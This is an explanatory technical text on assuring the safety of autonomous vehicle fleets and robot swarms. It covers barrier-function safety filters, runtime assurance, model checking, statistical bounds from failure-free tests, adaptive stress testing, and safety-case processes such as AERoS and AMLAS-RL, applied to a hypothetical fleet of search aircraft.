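Real vehicles move continuously, so a grid of squares is a clumsy way to describe their motion. A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a function $h$ of the system's state that is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. The safety condition limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as the system approaches the edge.

Take two vehicles a distance $d$ apart that must stay at least 4 metres from each other. Let

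$$h = d - 4, \qquad \dot h \ge -0.5\,h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ per second. At 10 metres, $h$ is 6, so the vehicles may close at up to 3 m/s. At 5 metres they may close at only 0.5 m/s, and at 4 metres they may not close at all. If they always approach as fast as the condition allows, they go from 10 metres to 6.2 in two seconds and are still 4.04 metres apart after ten.

A CBF *filter* takes the policy's proposed action $u_{\text{raw}}$ and finds the closest one that meets the condition:

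$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{raw}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_k(u) \ge -0.5\,h_k \ \text{ for every constraint } k.$$

If two vehicles are 10 metres apart and their policies would have them approach each other at 5 m/s, the filter reduces the closing speed to 3 m/s. A fleet of twenty vehicles has 190 pairs, and each pair has its own constraint, in addition to any constraints for obstacles and boundaries.

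To avoid a central computation, engineers can divide each pair's limit between the two vehicles. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their speeds towards each other, the condition $v_1 + v_2 \le 0.5h$ holds when neither speed exceeds $0.25h$, which is 1.5 m/s at 10 metres. An equal split can be stricter than necessary. If vehicle 2 moves away at 1 m/s, vehicle 1 could safely approach at 4 m/s, but its share limits it to 1.5 m/s. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, therefore give a larger share to whichever vehicle is approaching the other. They also mention GCBF+, a 2025 method in which neural networks learn the barrier functions. It scales to more than a thousand agents, but its learned barriers are unverified.

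### When no permitted action is left

The calculation above assumes that the vehicles know their current distance and can change speed at once. Suppose instead that they have been waiting 10 metres apart and then approach as fast as the filter allows, using distance measurements that are two seconds old. For the first two seconds the filter permits 3 m/s, because the measurements still show 10 metres. By then the vehicles are at the 4-metre minimum and still closing at 3 m/s. They are 1 metre apart before the measurements show that they have passed the minimum and the filter makes them separate.

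Inertia causes a similar problem even with perfect measurements. The permitted speed grows in proportion to the remaining distance, but the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. For a vehicle that can brake at 2 m/s² and is 28 metres from a stationary one, $h = 24$ and the condition permits 12 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes $12^2/(2 \times 2) = 36$ metres, but only 24 are available. Although the vehicle has obeyed the rule so far, it can no longer brake hard enough to keep obeying it.

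Constraints can also contradict each other. Suppose a vehicle in a narrow channel has one neighbour 5 metres ahead and another 5 metres behind, both coming towards it at 2 m/s. Neither gap is allowed to shrink faster than 0.5 m/s, so the vehicle would have to move backwards at 1.5 m/s to satisfy one constraint and forwards at 1.5 m/s to satisfy the other. Neighbours that ran the same filter and could slow down in time would not cause this situation, but a boat from outside the fleet might.

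Gadipudi and colleagues account for inertia by applying the barrier condition twice, so that it limits acceleration as well as speed. In some states, there is still no available acceleration that satisfies the condition. The filter is then allowed to violate it at a steep penalty, which keeps the calculation solvable but gives up the guarantee in the states where it matters most.

### Runtime assurance and filters that remain feasible

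In *runtime assurance*, a monitor watches an untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, and hands control to a simpler, trusted backup when a limit is near. Engineers then have to establish that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, whatever the neural network outputs. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe. It therefore has to check whether the backup could still do so after the next action, because checking only whether the vehicle is safe now can trigger the switch too late.

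Xu and colleagues build this check into a barrier filter for automated cars. Their backup brakes every car to a stop along its route. For each proposed action, the filter predicts the cars' paths if they take that action and then brake, and finds the smallest clearance along the way. It limits how fast this predicted clearance may shrink. If braking keeps all the cars apart now, braking will also be permitted at the next step, so there is always a permitted action, a property called *recursive feasibility*.

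The researchers tested the filters on ten deliberately poor driving policies, with 12 or 16 simulated cars on each of two road layouts. Each filter had 60 one-minute runs:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
| Barrier condition on the next step only | 0.61 | – | 0.91 |
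| Plain switching to the backup | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| New filter, central | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| New filter, separate for each car | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Plain switching, the closest of these methods to basic runtime assurance, was as safe as the new filter and almost as efficient, but it braked 20 times as often because it replaced any action that failed the check instead of adjusting it slightly. The central version was no safer, and with 20 or more cars it could not finish its calculation within the 0.1 seconds between control steps. The separate filters took an average of 8 milliseconds with 50 cars.

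The separate filters depend on the cars agreeing about how to divide the available space. Over a tenth of a second, the line between two moving cars turns slightly, so two equal shares may no longer add up to the pair's limit. Xu and colleagues have both cars measure their movements along a shared direction, which each car calculates from the same broadcast positions and routes. When they used a plain half split instead, 4 of the 60 runs entered states where the guarantee no longer held, although none led to a collision.

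The guarantee holds only if the cars move exactly as the model predicts, messages arrive without delay and every vehicle cooperates. All the tests were simulations. A defence fleet might also need a different backup, since a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air and might have to fly in a holding circle instead. Engineers would have to show that the circles of neighbouring aircraft do not cross, because a backup that is safe for one vehicle may be dangerous if all of them start it together.

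### Training a policy to do without the filter

A filter takes computing time, and a central one also needs data from the whole team. In the study by Gadipudi and colleagues, the central calculation took 0.3 milliseconds with three agents and 16.9 milliseconds with twenty, which is a third of the time between control steps. They therefore tried to develop policies that need a filter only during training.

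Three simulated agents trained behind a filter with a standard learning algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. While the filter was in place, a dangerous proposed action and a safe one often led to the same filtered action, so training did not favour the safe one. The filter had also prevented the near-collisions from which the agents might have learned to recover.

As a remedy, the researchers train the policy on the actions that the agents carried out instead of the ones it proposed. They also generate artificial situations just short of a collision, run the filter on them, and train the policy to imitate the actions it outputs. No agent has to enter these situations, so training remains free of collisions.

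Policies trained in this way, with only local observations, had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three agents. That is strong evidence for those layouts, but it is still compatible with a true collision rate of about 1 in 600 episodes. A policy trained with three agents also had no collisions when run with up to eight. With twenty agents at random starting points, collisions occurred in 3.3% of episodes. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five small quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, and a ground computer ran the policy.

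Gadipudi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance of a collision that depends on the imitation error in training, provided that the artificial situations cover those the agents will meet. The proof applies to agents that can set their speed directly; for agents with inertia, the researchers relied on tests. Removing the filter therefore replaces a limit on every action with a measured collision rate, which is also what constrained training provides.

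Keeping the filter while training the policy to rely on it less seems safer. Xu and colleagues did this by penalising their policies whenever the filter changed an action. The share of actions changed fell from 13.7% to 6.1%. Without the filter, the retrained policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89 before retraining.

### Safe vehicles in a fleet that stops

Safety filters can cause a *deadlock*, in which aircraft stop making progress without breaking any separation rule, such as when two of them wait forever on either side of a narrow gap. If two vehicles approach each other head-on, the filter makes the smallest correction that keeps them apart, which is to slow them down. Nothing in the calculation favours a turn to one side, so they end up nose to nose just over 4 metres apart. Reis and colleagues showed in 2021 that barrier filters can create such stable resting points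 away from the goal. Gadipudi and colleagues cite that result and add a sideways component to the controller from which their policy learns.

The grid experiments by Yang and Yoshida show how much movement a cautious shield can suppress. Their agents had to reach targets on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles, choosing at random among the permitted moves:

| Agents | Shield | View in squares | Collision | Shield had no safe action | All reached their targets |
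|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | – | 73% | – | 27% |
| 2 | Cautious | 1 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | Permissive | 1 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| 3 | None | – | 97% | – | 3% |
| 3 | Cautious | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 3 | Permissive | 1 | 0% | 41% | 26% |
| 3 | Permissive | 2 | 0% | 2% | 53% |

The cautious shield often kept the agents where they were. The permissive one let two agents move freely, but with three agents it often reached a state where it could not guarantee that any action was safe. Extending the view by one square almost eliminated that problem. The agents moved at random, which made all the arrival rates worse than a trained policy's would be, so the differences between shields are more informative than the rates themselves.

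Running the same monitor on every vehicle also creates a possible common-mode failure, since one jammed position signal could stop the whole fleet. The search for the boat would then stop, even though each vehicle was doing what its safety system requires. Stopping can cause problems for the vehicles too, as the US Navy found when its idling drone boats had to be towed to shore. Hovering aircraft burn fuel, so a deadlock in the air eventually becomes a fuel emergency.

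Designers can forbid some deadlocks. In one of Adalat and colleagues' tasks, two trains meet on a single track, and the rule is that neither may ever be deadlocked. The rule works because the software can detect when two trains block each other. It doesn't ensure that the trains arrive, since a train that never leaves the station also satisfies it. A fixed order of priority can also break a tie, provided that every vehicle uses the same order.

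### Which rules a shield or filter can enforce

A rule suits these methods if a violation shows up at a definite moment, the vehicles can measure what the rule refers to, and some action can always prevent the violation. Separation and geographic limits usually meet all three conditions. Many other things that commanders want from a fleet do not:

| Rule | Enforceable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at least 4 metres apart | Yes | It depends on positions, speeds and braking ability |
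| Stay inside a mapped area | Yes | It depends on position, if the vehicle can turn or stop in time |
| Do not enter an area until an operator permits it | Yes | Temporal logic can express it with W |
| Find the boat eventually | No | No finite search breaks the rule, because the boat could still turn up later |
| Find the boat within two hours | Rarely | No action can guarantee it |
| Collide in at most one mission in 10,000 | Only at a price | Any shield that guarantees it must also block some acceptable policies |
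| Keep away from swimmers | In part | The vehicle first has to detect them |
| Respond in proportion to a threat | Not as it stands | Someone would have to define "proportion" in terms of things the vehicle can measure |

Even an enforceable rule is only as reliable as the measurements it depends on. If interference shifts an aircraft's satellite navigation reading 200 metres to the west, a correct shield will let the aircraft fly up to 200 metres past the eastern boundary.

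## Proving and testing properties of the whole group

A shield cannot enforce "find the boat eventually", but engineers can check before deployment whether a group would follow such a rule in every situation a model allows. They can also run the group many times and calculate how strong the evidence is if it never fails.

### Stating a property and checking every state

*Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) studies the *alpha algorithm*, a hand-written rule for keeping robots together. Each robot drives forwards and regularly checks by radio which robots are in range. If fewer than α respond, it turns round. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction, which stops the swarm from collapsing in on itself.

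The property to check is that every robot that loses the group eventually rejoins it. In temporal logic, this becomes

$$\text{for every robot } i:\quad G\,F\ con_i,$$

where $con_i$ means that robot $i$ has at least α neighbours in range, G means "always" and F means "now or at some later time". At every moment, then, the robot is either connected or will be later. Without the G, a robot could rejoin once, drive off for good and still satisfy the formula.

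Even with the G, the formula allows behaviour that a designer might not want, just as a reward can. It sets no deadline, so a robot that takes a year to return still complies. If α is 1, ten robots that split into five distant pairs also comply, because each has a neighbour.

*Model checking* tests a formula against every possible run of a model:

1. Engineers describe each robot by a finite set of states and the moves between them. Dixon and colleagues used a small square grid, with each robot facing north, south, east or west.
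2. The software starts with every permitted starting arrangement, adds every arrangement that one move can produce, and repeats this until it finds nothing new.
3. It searches the result for a run that breaks the formula. A finite model has to revisit some state in any endless run, so the software looks for a path that leads into a loop in which some robot is never connected.
4. It either returns that path as a counterexample or reports that none exists.

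After finding a counterexample, people have to decide whether the algorithm is wrong or the model is too crude. Dixon and colleagues expect to repeat this process several times, refining the algorithm or the model each time.

Properties of the whole group are hard to prove because the group has so many possible states. A robot on a 5×5 grid with four headings has 100 states, not counting what it is doing. Ten such robots have $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ joint states. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all.

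### Counting vehicles instead of naming them

If the vehicles are interchangeable, it may not matter which one is where. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) describes the usual shortcut, which records only how many agents are in each state. With $n$ vehicles and $k$ states, the number of possible records is

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}.$$

For ten vehicles with 100 states each, this reduces $10^{20}$ joint states to about $4 \times 10^{13}$, which is still a lot. Counting helps much more when there are many vehicles with few states. A hundred robots with six states each have more than $10^{77}$ joint states, but only about 97 million different counts.

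Counting models therefore tend to include what robots are doing but not where they are. They usually include probabilities too. Suppose that in each step a searching robot has a 20% chance of having to avoid a collision, and otherwise a 10% chance of finding an object. Of 100 searching robots, on average 20 will then switch to avoiding a collision, 8 will switch to picking up an object and 72 will keep searching. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can use these probabilities to calculate, for example, the chance that the group finishes within an hour.

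Konur, Dixon and Fisher used PRISM in this way for a swarm of foraging robots and checked properties such as the swarm's energy. *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers* (Li, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the results agreed well with earlier simulations. This agreement is reassuring for a task that depends mostly on averages. But twenty robots can have the same counts whether they are spread across a field or jammed in a doorway, so a model with a fixed chance of avoidance cannot show that crowding makes collisions more likely.

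### Proofs for any number of vehicles

A property proved for a group of ten vehicles may not hold for eleven. *Parameterised verification* tries to prove a property for every group size at once, often by finding a *cutoff*. If the property holds for all groups up to the cutoff size, it also holds for all larger groups.

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) proved that for one class of systems the cutoff is the number of different robots mentioned in the property. In its example, robots move forwards along separate tracks. Each robot has a position sensor that can be wrong by one, stops once the sensor reads 3 or more, and must come to rest in the zone between positions 2 and 4. The property "every robot that enters the zone stays in it" concerns one robot at a time, so checking a single robot proves it for any number. The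 property "when one robot stops, it knows that every other robot is in the zone" concerns pairs, so checking two robots is enough. Checking two robots also showed that a robot that stops cannot know that the others have stopped too, because their sensors may give different readings.

The proof shows that ignoring all but two robots in any run of a large group leaves a possible run of the two-robot system. It also shows that any run of two robots becomes a run of a larger group if every extra robot copies the first one.

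The alternative is to check each group size directly, which soon becomes impractical:

| Robots | Joint states | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 18 seconds |
| 60 | $3.6 \times 10^{57}$ | 14 minutes |
| 90 | Not computed | Unfinished after an hour |

The software handled far more than $10^{20}$ states because it stores large sets of similar states as compact formulas. It probably also helped that the robots hardly affect one another. A robot in this class of systems either acts alone, without influencing the rest, or takes a step that all of them take together, so no robot can block a particular neighbour. The result therefore doesn't cover crowding, one of the main reasons to worry about a larger fleet. All the robots must also be identical, and the property may not use "at the next step", because formulas containing it could be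 used to count the robots.

In a later paper, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015), Kouvaros and Lomuscio relaxed some of these restrictions so that robots could also affect one another through their surroundings. The method follows a few robots individually and combines all the others into one abstract agent, which records which states those robots occupy but not how many are in each. If robots have three possible states, there are only seven such records, whether the swarm has ten members or ten thousand.

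If the abstract system satisfies a property, so does every larger swarm of real robots in the model. A failed check does not by itself prove that any of these swarms can violate the property. The abstract agent can still record a state as occupied after the only robot in it has left, so a counterexample may describe behaviour that is impossible for an actual swarm.

The researchers used the method to check the alpha algorithm for the property that each robot knows it will always reconnect. In their model, all the robots start in the same grid square and choose their directions from there. The model therefore represents radio contact but not collisions, so robots running an algorithm that passes the check could still crash into one another in practice.

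In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano extended the approach to robots that act with given probabilities. They note that no algorithm can settle every such question, so their procedure is partial. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) points out that a property may hold only for groups above a minimum size. For example, five search aircraft might be able to relay a message to base when two could not. A fleet likely to lose members therefore needs a proof for the number that might remain as well as the number that took off.

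Engineers can also prove properties of each vehicle first and then combine them. *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* describes a project on small groups of autonomous sea vessels that checked each vessel's software design, then checked the swarm's properties against the combined specifications. This approach keeps each proof small and suits a mixed fleet. However, it works only if the individual specifications together imply the group property, and they did not in the grid worlds of Altmann and colleagues.

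### Groups controlled by neural networks

The systems described so far follow rules that a person wrote as a short list of states. A trained policy has no such list. Its inputs are continuous, and if it has memory, its action depends on everything it has observed.

Proof is possible for many networks because their units use a function called ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Such a network consists of many linear pieces, so verification software can translate it, along with a linear model of the vehicles' motion, into a large set of linear conditions. Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio used this kind of method in 2020 to check properties with a time limit in groups of agents without memory.

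In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) extended it to groups whose networks have memory, and to properties without a time limit. They combine two techniques. The first, *bound propagation*, calculates upper and lower limits for each quantity and carries them forward from step to step. It is fast, but the limits become looser over time. In one example, a tiny network always outputs 0, but the calculated upper limit is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so bound propagation can prove that the output is at most 2 after two steps but not after three. The second technique solves the conditions exactly and proves that the output is always 0, but it takes much longer.

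To prove that something holds forever, the software looks for an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that includes every starting state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe however long it runs. Hosseini and colleagues used this method to prove that one small network would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely, but that task has only one agent.

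The multi-agent test used groups of two and four agents trained to spread out over fixed landmarks while avoiding collisions. Their networks had two memory layers of eight units each. The test checked whether the first agent would reach a landmark and stay there, and whether it would keep returning to one, within limits of up to nine steps. Checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

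Hosseini and colleagues report that "reaches and stays" held while "keeps returning" failed, but the first implies the second as they write the formulas, so a formula or a verdict must be wrong. This does not affect the timings, which are more informative than the verdicts about the method's limits.

Two nested limits of nine steps cover at most 18 steps, which is less than two seconds of flight for a controller that acts ten times a second. Both properties concerned only one agent's position, so the test did not establish that the agents would avoid each other or cover all the landmarks. The proofs also apply to a simplified motion model, because the researchers replaced curved functions with straight segments. They can make these segments as short as they like, but shorter segments add conditions and take longer to check.

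In 2026, proofs about learned behaviour still covered only small groups. The contracts that Adalat and colleagues certified covered two or three learning agents in their default tests, whereas Leskinen's simulated naval fleet had 24 boats. A cutoff could extend a proof from a small group to larger ones, but vehicles that swerve around each other do not meet the conditions of the 2013 theorem.

### Comparing models, simulations and robots

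A proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on, so in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) at the University of Bristol compared several kinds of evidence about the same swarm, an approach they call *corroborative*. Their case study was a public cloakroom where robots carry stored items to a delivery area. Five robots, each 25 centimetres wide, searched a 3.7 by 3.7 metre arena for three carriers, the platforms that hold the items.

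The main safety rule barred robots from ever entering a red zone in front of the fire exit. No more than one robot at a time could be in the amber zone around it. Another rule required fewer than 10% of the robots to be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. This limit allows up to nine stationary robots there in a swarm of 100, but none in a group of five.

The researchers used four levels of evidence:

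- A simple simulation, with perfect object detection, ran 1,000 times.
- A detailed physics simulation, using the same code as the real robots, ran 10 times.
- Real robots ran 5 times, with cameras tracking their positions.
- A formal model in PRISM counted how many robots were in each of six states, such as searching or avoiding a collision. The researchers filled it with data from the simulations and checked about 55 properties.

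Each run lasted 200 seconds. The simulations, the formal analysis and the physical tests all agreed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule. In the simple simulation's data, the model checker produced a counterexample in which a robot had entered the red zone by time step 11. The levels disagreed about how bad the problem was:

| Average time per 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
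|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The simple simulation apparently understated the problem even more. The formal model built from its data marked the red zone as occupied in 14 of 200 time steps, compared with 46 of 200 for the detailed simulation.

Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' random movements and to small simulation errors that add up during a run. With only five physical runs, chance may explain part of the gap. The cameras could also lose a robot under a carrier. Positions were available 79% to 90% of the time, and one robot went untracked for 22.8 seconds.

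The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The formal model's numbers came from the simulations, so its results could hardly differ from theirs. The model also used averages over all the runs, which can hide an unusual run. The robots wandered at random and nothing in their programs kept them away from the fire exit, so almost any test would have found the violation. The researchers suggest adding a radio beacon at the exit and repeating the checks. A swarm that broke the rule only rarely would be a much harder test of the method.

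Building the model revealed other problems. The robots spent more time avoiding collisions than doing their work, so the swarm could stay busy without delivering anything. The verification engineers also noticed that the simple simulation had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one. These robots followed hand-written rules. With a trained policy, engineers would first have to find a small set of states that describes what the network does, and they might not find one.

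### What failure-free runs show

Engineers can test a policy by running it, without needing a model of it. However, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), a survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, concludes that testing and simulation alone cannot provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. This is partly because showing that a failure is rare takes many runs.

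If the true chance of failure is $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 failure-free runs, the bound is about 1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 failure-free runs. A simulator that completes one run per second would finish them in just over eight hours, but a real fleet flying ten missions a day would need more than eight years. If one run fails, the same bound requires about 47,000 runs.

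| Failure-free independent runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Where this number might come from |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | The gusty runs among 300, if 2% are gusty |
| 15 | 18% | Missions in which a fleet of 20 makes 300 flights |
| 300 | 1% | A day or so of slow simulation |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | A large simulation campaign |

In the first row, the 1% bound applies only to the mix of weather in the test. A team that fails in more than a third of gusty searches could still have produced the same results in those 300 runs.

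The second row concerns independence. If 20 aircraft fly 15 missions together without a failure, a manufacturer could report 300 flights without a failure, but a shared fault that would stop all 20 at once has had only 15 chances to appear. Repeating the same starting arrangement with tiny changes creates a similar problem, since the runs mostly test the same thing.

The bound also applies to only one version of the policy. Retraining can change behaviour in any situation, so in principle engineers have to restart the count of test runs after every update. Selecting among versions weakens the evidence further. Suppose engineers train 14 policies that each fail in 1% of runs, test each one 300 times and deploy one that never failed. Each policy has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing the policy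 first and then testing it on new runs.

### Searching for likely failures

Random testing produces mostly ordinary runs. *Adaptive stress testing* uses a learning algorithm to search for failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. The algorithm controls the simulated disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors or another pilot's manoeuvres, while the system under test responds as usual.

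An algorithm that only wanted a crash could produce one with an absurd hurricane. The method therefore looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure},$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability in state $s_t$. In practice, the algorithm earns a reward for causing a failure, loses points for unlikely disturbances and, in a run without a failure, loses fewer points the closer it came to one.

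Suppose two search aircraft collide if gusts push one of them three units sideways over three steps. Gusts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A single gust of three units would cause the collision, but so would three gusts of one unit each, and that sequence is about 20 times as likely. The search for failures would favour the three moderate gusts, which an engineer looking for extreme weather might never think to test.

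For a fleet, the algorithm could also delay messages, disable a vehicle or shift a position reading. This is well suited to finding failures that depend on several small events at once, such as a message arriving late just as two aircraft enter the gap. However, it makes the search larger. With 20 vehicles and five possible faults for each, there are 100 choices for a single fault in each step and $10^{20}$ sequences of ten such faults, which equals the number of joint states that was too large for the simple model checker.

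A failure that the search finds is useful evidence because engineers can replay it and look for the cause, though they still have to check that it doesn't depend on a simulator error. The search doesn't measure the overall failure rate, since the algorithm chooses disturbances to cause failures. For the same reason, engineers cannot count its failure-free runs towards the 300 or 30,000.

If the search finds no weaknesses, there may be none, or the algorithm may have stopped too early or kept trying variations of the same idea. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers' training was in effect a search for weaknesses in the hiders' defence, and it would have missed box surfing if it had stopped too early.

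## Safety cases and national rules for acceptance

Proofs, filters and test runs each support one narrow statement about a fleet. Before an armed force accepts the fleet for a job, somebody has to combine these statements to show that the fleet is acceptably safe. Engineers do this with a *safety case*, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two.

Suppose the claim is that the five search aircraft will not hit one another, and the evidence is 300 simulated searches without a collision. The argument connecting them must show that the simulator behaves like the real aircraft, that the searches cover the weather the fleet will meet, and that the aircraft fly with the software the engineers tested. A reviewer can challenge each step separately, which is hard to do with a bare test report.

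A safety case can look complete and still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who compiled the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year flying record was safe anyway. Assessors could likewise assume that a trained fleet is safe because it has a long record of good simulation results.

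### AERoS and its six stages

The cloakroom robots that kept entering the fire-exit zone were a test case for AERoS, a process for building a safety case for a swarm. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, divide the work into six stages:

1. *Scoping.* Engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and its task, and list hazards for the whole group, such as robots blocking a walkway. One robot's fault can grow into such a hazard by affecting its neighbours.
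2. *Requirements.* They turn the hazards into numerical limits, with separate limits for faultless operation, partial faults and the worst acceptable case.
3. *Data.* They decide what each robot can know (in the cloakroom, robots exchange data only within 5 metres). They also choose the test environments and the measures of success before anyone builds the behaviour.
4. *Building the behaviour.* Designers write or evolve rules for individual robots that should produce the right group behaviour, and record their reasons.
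5. *Verification.* Engineers pick a method for each requirement. Simulated or physical tests suit a faulty wheel, which is hard to describe in a formal model, while a probabilistic model suits the question of how long robots stand still.
6. *Deployment.* They test the swarm in realistic conditions, with a way to shut all of it down, and log where they expect real behaviour to differ from the tests.

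Each stage ends with its own argument, and the six arguments together form the safety case. If verification fails, the engineers return to an earlier stage.

In the cloakroom, a collision counts as high-impact above 0.5 metres per second. The swarm must have fewer than one such collision in a day of faultless operation. Any increase in that number must stay below 0.1% when communication fails completely in 10% of the robots, or when half the wheel motors fail in 50% of the robots. These figures are example targets, not measurements of a real swarm's performance. A safety engineer reviewed them, and the researchers checked nearly all of their requirements in a simulator.

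The 0.1% limit would be almost impossible to test by counting collisions. If a faultless swarm averages one high-impact collision every two days, an increase of 0.1% means one extra collision in 2,000 days. Suppose engineers run the swarm for $T$ days with the communication faults and $T$ days without them. The difference between the two counts would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{T}$, so they could distinguish the increase from chance only if

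$$0.0005\,T \ge 1.96\sqrt{T}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T \gtrsim 15 \text{ million days}.$$

That is about 42,000 years for each condition. Engineers could count near misses instead, but would then have to argue that near misses predict collisions. A design limit would be easier to defend, and Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest capping the robots' speed. If 0.5 metres per second is the speed at which two robots approach each other, capping each robot at 0.25 metres per second, an eighth of its top speed, would rule out high-impact collisions between them.

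### Emergence and learning together

AERoS adapts AMLAS, a process from the University of York. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers *offline supervised learning*, in which software, such as a car's object detector, learns from labelled examples before use. Abeywickrama and colleagues kept AMLAS's six stages but treated emergence, rather than learning, as the main source of difficulty. They suggest using AMLAS alongside AERoS for swarms whose individual robots also learn.

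That suggestion does not quite fit a fleet trained by MARL. Joint training shapes the individual policies and the group's behaviour at the same time, so engineers cannot assure one aircraft first and the group afterwards. They also have no labelled examples to check, because the aircraft generate their own experience, which depends on what their partners do.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, also at York, have since adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). Their version, AMLAS-RL, replaces the usual datasets with three plans. The training plan covers the simulator and how practice runs begin and end, and the internal test plan sets out how the developers check their own work. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see.

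The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. The verifiers tested it from random starting points, as the developers had, and also from points close to the obstacle:

| Measure | Required | Developers' 1,000 runs | Verifiers' 500 random runs | Verifiers' 250 runs starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
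| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Steps in unsafe zones, on average | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise going back to revise the plans. The result shows why a test that the developers did not design is useful, but the evidence on reaching the goal is weak in every column. A result of 60.2% from 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 63%, and 57.6% from 250 runs is compatible with about 51 to 64%. The unsafe-zone requirement also forbids any stay of more than 20 steps, so an average of 15.9 does not show that the vehicle met it.

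The study also contains the kind of mistake a safety-case review should catch. Its printed model-checking formulas swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so as written they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results make sense, but checking the wrong formula would support the wrong claim even if the calculation were correct.

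AMLAS-RL closes much of the gap for a single learning vehicle. It covers the reward, the simulator and the risk that a policy scores highly through unwanted behaviour. However, it has no steps for partners that learn together, and its only example is simulated. A fleet's engineers could take the group hazards and fault limits from AERoS and the three plans from AMLAS-RL, then add partner swaps and shared faults to the verification plan. The combination would still need a full trial, which AERoS had not had at publication.

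York has also published guidance on whole systems. Its SACE process covers autonomous systems in complex environments, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*. The later BIG argument also covers the people and organisations around a system, according to the Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*. Both help connect a trained component to the rest of a safety case, but they are general methods rather than tests for jointly trained groups.

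### A safety argument for five search aircraft

A short safety case for the search fleet could start from this claim: "Five aircraft running version 7 of the joint policy can search this stretch of sea by day, in winds of up to 10 metres per second, without unacceptable risk to people or other aircraft." The number of aircraft, the version and the weather all belong in the claim, because the evidence covers nothing else. It depends on six smaller claims:

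| Claim | Evidence needed | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stay at least 4 metres apart | A proof for the safety filter, with measured delays and position errors | Delays longer than the proof allows |
| They stay inside the search area | Tests of the boundary filter, including with jamming | One false position signal that misleads all five |
| If an aircraft or radio link fails, the rest get home | Simulated and real flights with faults at random times | Combinations of faults that nobody tried |
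| One fault is unlikely to disable all five | Failure-free runs, counted as missions rather than flights; a backup with separate software | A blind spot in the simulator |
| The simulator represents the aircraft and the sea | Matched simulated and real flights, including in gusts | Agreement only in calm weather |
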